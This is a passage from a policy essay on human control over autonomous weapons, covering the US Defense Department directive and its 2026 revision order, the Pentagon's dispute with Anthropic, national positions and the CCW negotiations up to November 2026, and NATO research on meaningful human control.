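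Three people must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate judgement, that it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends or, if it cannot, will break off or request further input from the operator. At the second stage, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways, and that the legal review is complete. If the military need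 is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure.

Exempt weapons include supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and similar objects. They also include semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines at all.

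The radar-hunting munition from the previous section would need the review because its commander chooses only a model of radar. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank or aircraft. The munition would still need the review if it had a video link and an abort button, because it is offensive and the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defence.

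The line is less clear once the targets move. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may search for individual tanks thought to belong to the formation, or whether that would be a new target selection that no operator has made.

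A weapon's classification also depends on its intended use. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. Used this way, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. Commanders need the senior approval to switch a weapon to a more autonomous use that the exemptions don't cover.

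Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. According to Just Security, a natural reading is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may well be the practice, but the text of the directive allows such weapons to be approved.

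### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum does not prescribe new wording. Its instruction on the directive refers to respect for "the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgement. The US government avoids the word "control" for weapons, but elsewhere the memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

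The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new text since, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. He warned that badly tested weapons could kill friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an incident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. Another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

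Other military documents were already moving towards less human involvement. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't contradict the chapter. But the assurance is stricter than the directive, which has never required a human in the loop.

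### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the department had a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over how the military could use the model. The department wanted it available for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow some uses, including fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's position was stricter than the directive, which permits such weapons after review.

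The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. An appeals court upheld the designation, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

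The June memorandum deals with the same question without naming a company. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no commercial supplier can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Under this policy, the government and its commanders decide how much human involvement a weapon needs. A supplier's own limit on autonomous use could count as an obstacle, even if the supplier set it because it considers the model too unreliable.

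The best-known military use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was for decision support, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not by itself restrict. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting, American forces used Claude to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

### British involvement and NATO's principles

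Britain's wording comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy of June 2022. The government opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This wording replaces "control" in Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" with "involvement". It commits the government to less than Lord Astor's promise nine years earlier that weapons would always be under human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

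"Context-appropriate" gives the armed forces roughly as much flexibility as "appropriate" gives the Americans. Under the policy, human involvement may mean supervising a weapon live or setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry argues that live supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which the ship's defences might have to engage faster than a person could react.

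The reference to the whole life cycle can be read in two ways. The stricter reading requires people to be meaningfully involved at every stage, including when the weapon is in use. The looser one allows careful work by designers and planners to make up for an operator who contributes little at the end. Boulanin and colleagues reject that substitution, but the British wording does not clearly rule it out.

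NATO has no common rule on human control of weapons. Its AI strategy, which defence ministers adopted in October 2021, contains six principles of responsible use, none of which is human control: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept these principles.

Two of NATO's AI principles come close to requiring meaningful human control. Under the principle of responsibility, members are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human must be clearly responsible. The same phrase appears in the ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, where the duty falls on the department's personnel. The principle of governability calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to detect unintended behaviour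 and switch a system off. NATO's principles apply to all military AI, from logistics software to missiles, which may explain why they are so general. They don't specify how much a person must know before a strike or how long that person must have to decide, so each ally can keep its own wording.

### What China, Russia and Austria want

China supports a ban, but on a very small class of weapons. In its CCW working papers of 2018 and 2022 it lists five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable:

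- They carry enough of a payload to be lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire execution of the task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five to be banned, adding an off switch is enough to exempt it. An army seems to have little reason to want a weapon with all five, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation had also said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development.

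The 2022 paper adds a class of acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. China says this means that people can use them reliably and suspend them at any time, and that they comply with humanitarian law. The radar-hunting munition without a link fits neither class. Nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable, but it responds to only one signal and learns nothing, so it isn't unacceptable either. Many of the weapons that other governments argue about also fall between the two classes.

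Russia opposes a new treaty and considers existing law sufficient. Its working papers define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition such as the Harpy is arguably ordnance, so this definition might not cover it.

In its papers, Russia accepts human control as an important limit on autonomous weapons and mentions ways of exercising it, such as restricting targets, area and duration, and letting an operator deactivate the system. These measures overlap with those of Boulanin and colleagues, but Russia would leave the specific forms of control to each state's discretion, so its position does not require a state to use any of them. Russia has also dismissed "meaningful human control" as a phrase that has nothing to do with law and only politicises the discussion.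 In its 2019 paper, it argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

Russia and the United States are rivals in most respects, but they share an interest in keeping this discretion. The draft under negotiation in Geneva had required a person to check AI-identified targets, but the two countries' delegations had that requirement removed in September 2026, according to Glavcom's summary.

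Austria, which had supported human control over individual attacks in 2014, wants a treaty with two parts. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot use under meaningful human control. The other would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting targets, duration and area, so that control remains meaningful in use. The legality of a weapon would then depend on the disputed phrase. Vagueness would matter more here than in a national policy, which the government that wrote it also interprets, because states could accuse one another of violating the treaty and would need to know what the phrase means.

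### An operator with a few seconds

Suppose that a machine finds targets and proposes them one after another. An operator has a few seconds for each and approves every one.

Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that something like this was a real prospect (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Iran war figure of a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to one every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone looked at each target, because many people can work at once and the forces may have checked targets later, but a small staff would not have had long for each one.

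Under the American directive, the weapon in this example is semi-autonomous if approving a target counts as selecting it. The directive lets software find, identify and cue potential targets as long as "operator control is retained" over the decision to select them. (Here it does use the word "control".) The weapon therefore avoids the review in which senior officials would check whether it meets the directive's standard for human judgement. The arrangement probably falls short of that standard, which also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, because the operator is doing almost exactly what the US government described in 2018 as exercising little or no judgement.

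The department could reply that the clause concerns design and that a hasty operator is a training problem, since the services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgement. That is a reasonable answer if the operator could have taken longer, but not if the system moves on after five seconds. The directive also may not cover the arrangement at all. It applies only to weapon systems, and a program that proposes targets may not count as one if it is separate from the aircraft or gun that strikes them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

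The system could pass or fail the British test. A person is clearly involved, but whether that involvement is meaningful depends on what the operator can see and how much the people who set the system's limits have already decided. If the system defends a ship and proposes only incoming missiles as targets, a few seconds may be enough. If it proposes people in a town, the ministry would have to argue that earlier work by designers and planners made the last step meaningful. The looser reading of "life cycle" would allow that argument.

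The case is also unclear under NATO's principles. The operator is identifiable, so somebody is responsible, and a working off switch would meet part of the principle of governability. The phrase "judgment and care" leaves the same doubt as the American clause. Nobody at NATO reviews a member's weapons against that phrase.

China's ban would not apply to this arrangement, because a human intervenes before every strike and can stop the process. China would count the arrangement as acceptable if the strikes complied with humanitarian law, since its idea of control depends on the power to suspend the weapon, not on how well anyone uses that power. Russia would leave the matter to the state that owns the system.

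Austria's standard ought to be the hardest to meet, and the operator fails it by Article 36's reasoning. But the standard might never apply. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover this system, because a person intervenes every time, even though that person approves everything. The treaty would regulate the radar-hunting munition over the closed desert, whose commander may have thought carefully about the launch.

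## The United Nations negotiations up to November 2026

Diplomats have been looking in Geneva since May 2014 for treaty wording that all parties could accept. By November 2026 they had agreed on a list of "elements" for an instrument, including a clause on control and human judgement, but had not agreed that the instrument would be binding. They had given themselves two more years to write it.

### The guiding principles of 2019

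The 2014 meeting was informal, as were two more in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the CCW's members set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is "open-ended", which in United Nations usage means that any member state may take part. Most participants represent governments.

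In November 2019, the CCW's members adopted 11 guiding principles, the group's best-known early product. Three of them concern the human role. People must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Interaction between humans and machines at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure that its use complies with the law. And armed forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

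"Interaction" is a much weaker word than "control", since it covers even the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The principles also set no minimum for interaction, because its amount and quality depend on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. They are not binding, but every CCW member accepted them, and later drafts reused much of their language.

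### How "context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful"

In 2023 the members gave the group a new task for 2024 to 2026. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last four words meant mainly that the group would not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding. This let governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one work on the same text.

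The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. When an early version appeared in July 2024, Article 36 (2024) expected delegations to weaken it at the coming session and thought agreement was unlikely.

By 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the word "meaningful" had to be dropped. The new phrase included wording that most of the governments in the previous section favoured. The United States prefers "judgement", Austria wants "control", and Britain already used "context-appropriate" in its own policy.

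The chair was not sure that delegations all meant the same thing by the new phrase. In a list of questions reprinted in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, he asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise judgement and control indirectly in some situations, for instance before a weapon selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control was necessary, and when. The phrase does not settle either question. The philosophers had disagreed with other writers about the first, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's bridge rules would settle the second in advance.

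Some people outside the talks saw the new wording as a loss. The side-event programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a discussion on 1 September 2026 with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### Five measures in the draft of December 2025

How much the change of adjective matters depends on the duties attached to the phrase. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) made human judgement and control a condition for complying with international law. It then listed five measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

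- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, a human assesses the legal obligations, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, among other things by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
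- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter, and forces use it only against "military objects".

These are more specific than anything in the American, British or NATO texts. They resemble the limits that Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020 but add a human legal assessment.

The radar-hunting munition over the closed desert would probably satisfy all five, even without a video link. Its type of target, area and flight time are fixed, and it does not learn during the flight. Nobody can call it off, but the "and/or" means that nobody has to be able to, because it crashes by itself when the hour ends. The draft therefore did not require supervision, and a weapon that nobody can stop could still be under "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

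The second measure is the obstacle to using the weapon over the farming valley, because the commander cannot anticipate who will be near the radar. The draft also prohibited using any autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. That prohibition probably rules out an attack in the valley, though a determined commander could argue about the word "adequately" in the second measure. Neither the measure nor the prohibition limits how old the commander's information may be.

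Under other parts of the draft, states should make sure that the weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood", through realistic testing and through training for operators and commanders. They should also provide interfaces that operators can understand and do what they can to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

All of this was provisional. The draft opened with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen a paragraph it had seemed to accept.

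### What the Red Cross missed in the July draft

On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report, which included the elements. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and asked states to keep the detail of the control measures. The draft had four of these measures and no longer included a fifth, which had contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC understood this as a restriction to objects that are military by nature and wanted it restored. Such objects keep their military status after the weapon is launched, so the restriction makes up for some of the control that the commander gives up.

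The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which neither the December nor the July version of the draft contained. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful strikes, including strikes on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It added that police forces might acquire these weapons and that armed groups might misuse them.

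Human Rights Watch wanted the same ban but was willing to wait for it. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form. The chair had suggested some revisions, and she also asked that the word "human" stay linked to both "judgment" and "control".

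### The last two days

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left. The UN published his explanation of the changes in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic meeting transcript that is not an official record.

He had taken out a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word implied a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations, so he left the subject to future negotiations.

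Another seemingly minor change affects control. Under the earlier draft, states were to ensure that people understood the weapon. The chair thought this was difficult to ensure, and under the new text states need only ensure that the weapon *can* be understood. A state could meet this requirement by writing a good manual and running a course, even if a particular commander did not understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the commander's actual understanding more important.

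Most first reactions were favourable. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it was, and Canada and France could live with it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Brazil said much the same. The chair then moved the paragraphs on human control, which he treated as a single package, to an informal session that evening.

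On Friday evening the group still had no final text. The chair suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so, and they reconvened at half past seven. They reached consensus during the night. The report is therefore dated 4 September, while a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, dated the agreement to Saturday 5 September.

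### What the September report contains

In den Bosch presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, which CCW members hold every five years. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described five groups of elements: a definition of the weapons; the application of humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations; a requirement for control and human judgement; measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle; and measures on responsibility and accountability.

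The definition, which diplomats call a "characterization", determines which weapons the other elements apply to. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the group understood the new version to depend on what a system can do. The group rejected proposals to define systems by their purpose or main function. This test is stricter than the American directive, under which a drone capable of operating autonomously can avoid review if its intended use is semi-autonomous.

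He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon falls under the definition if it attacks a class of targets and determines which of them to strike. The radar-hunting munition is therefore covered, because its commander chooses only a model of radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini's missiles, which divide a known line of tanks among themselves, probably are not. The American directive draws nearly the same distinction, and both texts leave it unclear which case the scattered tank formation falls under.

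The chair said that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Türkiye's delegate used the same phrase on the evening of the adoption. Unlike in the December draft, "human" now stands next to "judgment" only, which Docherty had asked the states to avoid. Read literally, the phrase requires a person to do the judging, but the control could come from something else, such as a timer or a geographical boundary built into the software. Many delegates would reject that reading, and a responsible chain of command points against it, but the change in wording was deliberate.

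The reference to law may also have become narrower. The July draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), which Human Rights Watch welcomed because it could also cover human rights law. In September the chair used the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which less clearly covers human rights law, especially when police use the weapon in peacetime.

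Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus on conditions that it asked the meeting to record. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read one of the control measures as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. These readings do not contradict the December draft, which did not require constant control either, but they show that a government may accept the clause while thinking it has conceded little.

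Austria was disappointed for the opposite reason. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The deletions included the requirement that a person check AI-identified targets, which the American and Russian delegations reportedly had removed. Reuters reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement in particular.

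Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. But according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), a German-language agency report, she also said that the document affirmed the need for human control, which she called the decisive point.

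The states that wanted a stronger text could have blocked this one, as Switzerland had hinted, but they had more to lose from failure than governments satisfied with existing law. Without a report, the campaign for a treaty would have had no agreed text to build on, while those governments' position would not have changed. A consensus body favours whoever minds failure least, which probably explains why the text was weakened at the end.

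The report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group continues its work.

### The vote in New York

Meanwhile, support for negotiations grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, just over half.

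Many more states supported the idea in New York. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. It received 163 votes, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voting against (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A year earlier, a less demanding resolution had received 156 votes in the committee, seven fewer (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The resulting General Assembly text had only asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

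General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. A state can vote for negotiations in New York knowing that another state will block them in Geneva, so some of the 163 governments that voted in favour might not sign a strict treaty.

### Two years to elaborate an instrument

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. Four days earlier, in a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The CCW's binding rules on particular weapons are set out in protocols.

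The delegates negotiated through the last night and finished early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that they gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements. The instrument could still be a political declaration, so the question of its legal nature, which delegates put aside in 2023, remains open.

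Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open". She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing treaty.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and called this a missed opportunity. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate laid out no clear path to a binding agreement after 13 years of discussion.

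These assessments differ mainly in what they compare the mandate with. Nakamitsu compared it with no mandate at all, a real possibility in a consensus body, while the ICRC and the campaigners compared it with what most states had asked for. The value of the two years will depend on whether the governments that prevented a negotiating mandate in 2026 have a reason to accept a binding protocol in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives them one.

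### Why some governments resisted

More than 100 states at the conference favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua, citing the Guardian and the Associated Press. The Guardian reported that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it still believed that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and both governments prefer national guidelines to an international treaty.

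In den Bosch summarised other states' reply in a Reuters interview that ThePrint carried in March. They argue that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, and that new rules might be needed to fill the gaps in accountability this could leave. Austria adds that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way.

The claim that existing law suffices is odd, because if the law already requires what the elements describe, a government should lose little by putting them in a treaty. One explanation for governments' reluctance is that treaties tend to acquire meanings their parties did not intend, which was partly what concerned Türkiye. It is not a party to the 1977 protocol from which many of the rules come, and it did not want its acceptance of the text to count as evidence that those rules bind everybody. It also wanted assurance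 that nothing in the report would restrict research and industry, or oblige it to share source code or training data. A less flattering explanation is that states that already have the technology do not want limits on it. Both explanations may apply to the same government.

Russia also told the preparatory committee that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive. Russia can block a protocol by itself in Geneva but not in the General Assembly, where 163 votes would be more than enough to start negotiations. A treaty made that way would not bind the five countries that voted no unless they chose to join it.

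## The NATO task group and its remit

The Geneva talks deal only with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. NATO's researchers considered a wider range of AI-based systems and asked only what must be in place for people to control them when armed forces use them. These systems include ones that fire missiles, sort radar contacts or suggest targets to an officer. The research therefore also covers operators who approve a target every few seconds.

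### Four activities in six years

The work began with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, a type of group that works out whether a subject deserves a longer study. Jurriaan van Diggelen's slides from October 2019, *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, list six institutes in the team: the US Air Force Research Laboratory; the American space agency NASA; TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research; Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory; Germany's Fraunhofer institutes; and FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. Sweden was not yet a member of NATO, but partner countries can join this kind of research. Van Diggelen, a senior researcher at TNO, has chaired several NATO groups on meaningful human control, according to the note introducing van Diggelen's research summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

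A workshop in Berlin, HFM-322, followed from 25 to 27 October 2021. Its organisers said they would approach the subject from human factors, the study of how people perform with machines, and would not duplicate the legal and ethical work going on elsewhere. The workshop's six themes included moral responsibility and how adversaries might disrupt control. Its results came out in June 2023.

The research task group, HFM-330, did the longest piece of work. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a Dstl paper that draws on this work, describes about four years of research, so the group must have started around the time of the Berlin workshop, well before the workshop's results appeared. The group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026,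 according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The STO also held a symposium on information warfare, HFM-377, in Amsterdam in October 2024, while the task group was still working.

The technology changed a good deal over those six years. The final report sorts AI into three generations: algorithms for planning, search and control; deep learning; and generative AI, which hardly anyone in the armed forces was using when the exploratory team met. It also discusses distributed AI. The differences between generations affect human control, because engineers can usually predict what a planning algorithm will do, whereas a generative model may respond quite differently after a small change in its input.

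### How an STO task group works

NATO does defence research in two ways. In one, a NATO body does the work with its own staff and facilities. In the other, which produced HFM-330, NATO provides only a forum, and countries choose whether to take part and use their own resources. A task group therefore depends on what its members' governments and institutes are willing to contribute.

Seven technical panels and a modelling and simulation group manage this shared research. National representatives and well-known scientists sit on them, oversee the technical quality of the work, and keep in touch with military users and other NATO bodies. They set up teams to work on particular subjects for a fixed period. Some teams are task groups, while others organise a workshop, symposium or course. The "HFM" in all four codes stands for the Human Factors and Medicine Panel.

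A country with no interest in an STO study can stay out of it. HFM-330 therefore did not have to find wording that Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept, and it could go into much more detail than the negotiators in Geneva.

The disadvantage is that its conclusions are not binding. NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, a 2022 overview of the organization's AI research, has a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or its members' governments. The Dstl paper has a similar disclaimer about British defence ministry policy. News coverage can easily give a different impression, since "NATO report" sounds like the alliance's view.

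The task group describes meaningful human control in terms of people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence what a system does. This is a working description, not a NATO definition. The six principles of responsible use have a higher status because the allies' defence ministers adopted them. The group's report discusses how meaningful human control relates to those principles, but it is not itself one of them.

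The work may still influence governments, since some of the researchers work for them. Dstl is part of the British defence ministry, and the title of its paper repeats two terms from the ministry's policy, "context appropriate" and "involvement". The paper uses the phrase "human control / involvement", as if the two were much the same, although the policy commits the ministry only to involvement. An official could use the group's research to improve involvement without committing to control.

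### A warship and some small boats

Van Diggelen's 2019 slides give an example of the kind of problem the researchers had in mind. A warship's crew notices small boats approaching, some of which are probably fishing boats. The crew also detects a fast contact that is probably an attack craft and an object in the air that is probably a drone. The slides describe the situation as unpredictable, manipulative, time-critical and ethical, with an overload of information. "Manipulative" presumably refers to an opponent who tries to mislead the crew, for instance by hiding among the fishing boats.

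A lawyer would ask which of the boats the crew may attack, while a human-factors researcher asks whether the crew can tell the boats apart in the time available and whether an officer would notice if the software had mislabelled one.

In an invented example, an officer faces 12 contacts, the fastest of which will arrive in three minutes. Checking each in turn allows 15 seconds per contact and leaves no time to decide what to do. The designers could instead have software sort the contacts and the officer examine only the two it classifies with low confidence. The officer would then have 90 seconds for each, but would depend on the software being right about the other ten. The legal duty to verify a target is the same in both arrangements, but the choice between them affects how well the officer can carry it out and which mistakes the officer is likely to miss.

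The slides also describe two opposing views of autonomous weapons. According to one, battle is too fast for people to be involved, so armed forces need autonomous AI, and "artificial ethics" could make war more humane. According to the other, people should control individual attacks, and only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee that they do. Both views assume that a machine cannot be both autonomous and under human control. The NATO research is worthwhile only if this assumption is sometimes wrong, and people can keep control of a fast system through its design, the limits they set and the way they share work with it. The "team design patterns" in the slides' title are reusable plans for sharing that work.

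For the same reason, the task group describes meaningful human control as part of a complex "socio-technical system", according to Nordic Defence Sector, a news site that summarised NATO's press release. The term means people, procedures and equipment that produce a result together. The group does not consider control a simple attribute of a machine. If that is right, nobody can permanently certify a weapon as controllable. A rested crew that has trained with the warship's software might be in control, while a tired crew that has just come aboard might be in control only nominally.

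According to the report, people may exercise control in real time or beforehand, alone or with others, and directly or indirectly. For example, the commander of the radar-hunting munition sets its area and flight time beforehand, while the officer on the warship acts in real time. The group treats both as possible forms of control, so its definition does not require a person at the console. The earlier accounts disagreed mainly about that requirement.

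### Whether the researchers left ethics out

The work does not divide neatly into ethics and law for the diplomats and deployment for the NATO researchers. The researchers' work also involves ethics, and "deployment" is a poor description of it. However, the Berlin organisers did decide not to duplicate legal and ethical work, and the group's central question is not whether people may delegate killing to a machine.

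The group's remit is broader than deployment, and the 17 methods it collected cover design and testing as well as use. Human systems integration, the term in the report's title, is the engineering practice of planning for a system's users from the start, including how many there will be, what skills they need and how much they can handle at once. For example, someone decides whether the officer will see 12 contacts or two before a navy deploys the warship's software.

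The researchers also considered ethics. Moral responsibility was one of the six themes in Berlin, and the abstract of the final report mentions ethical and legal concerns. Van Diggelen's research summary presents a paper written with Karel van den Bosch, Mark Neerincx and Marc Steen. The summary begins with the drone that may have chosen its own targets in Libya. It then discusses the ethical principle that moral decisions must remain under meaningful human control, and proposes methods of analysis, design and evaluation to put it into practice.

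The researchers take the ethical requirement from others and ask what would satisfy it. If no combination of crew, training and software gives people control over a certain weapon, a government that has promised meaningful human control should not use it. Even if some combination does, the weapon may still be unacceptable for another reason. Some people, for example, believe that a machine must never decide whom to kill, however well a person supervises it.

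The Dstl paper's reasons for involving people are system performance, resilience, safety, legality, and the ethical commitments of the organisations and states concerned. Some of these reasons last longer than others. If a person is involved only because the machine makes too many mistakes, designers may remove that person once the machine improves, but an ethical commitment to human decisions would still apply. A design team that records only "human approval required" will not know, five years later, whether it can safely drop the requirement.

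The exploratory team's institutes did not include a humanitarian or campaigning organisation, so critics might object, with some force, that defence laboratories are likely to assume autonomous weapons are coming and look for ways to make them acceptable. But people who want strict limits need much the same research. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow exceptions to their default only where a lower level of control is good enough, and research is needed to find out where that is.

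### Information warfare in Amsterdam

The 2024 symposium applied meaningful human control to systems that may not use weapons. It drew 180 participants from 28 countries, according to NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*. The programme, published by NATO STO, had separate sessions on physical warfare, information operations, operations combining domains such as land, sea and cyberspace, and the newest AI capabilities. Van Diggelen and Mark Draper chaired a panel on mixed topics.

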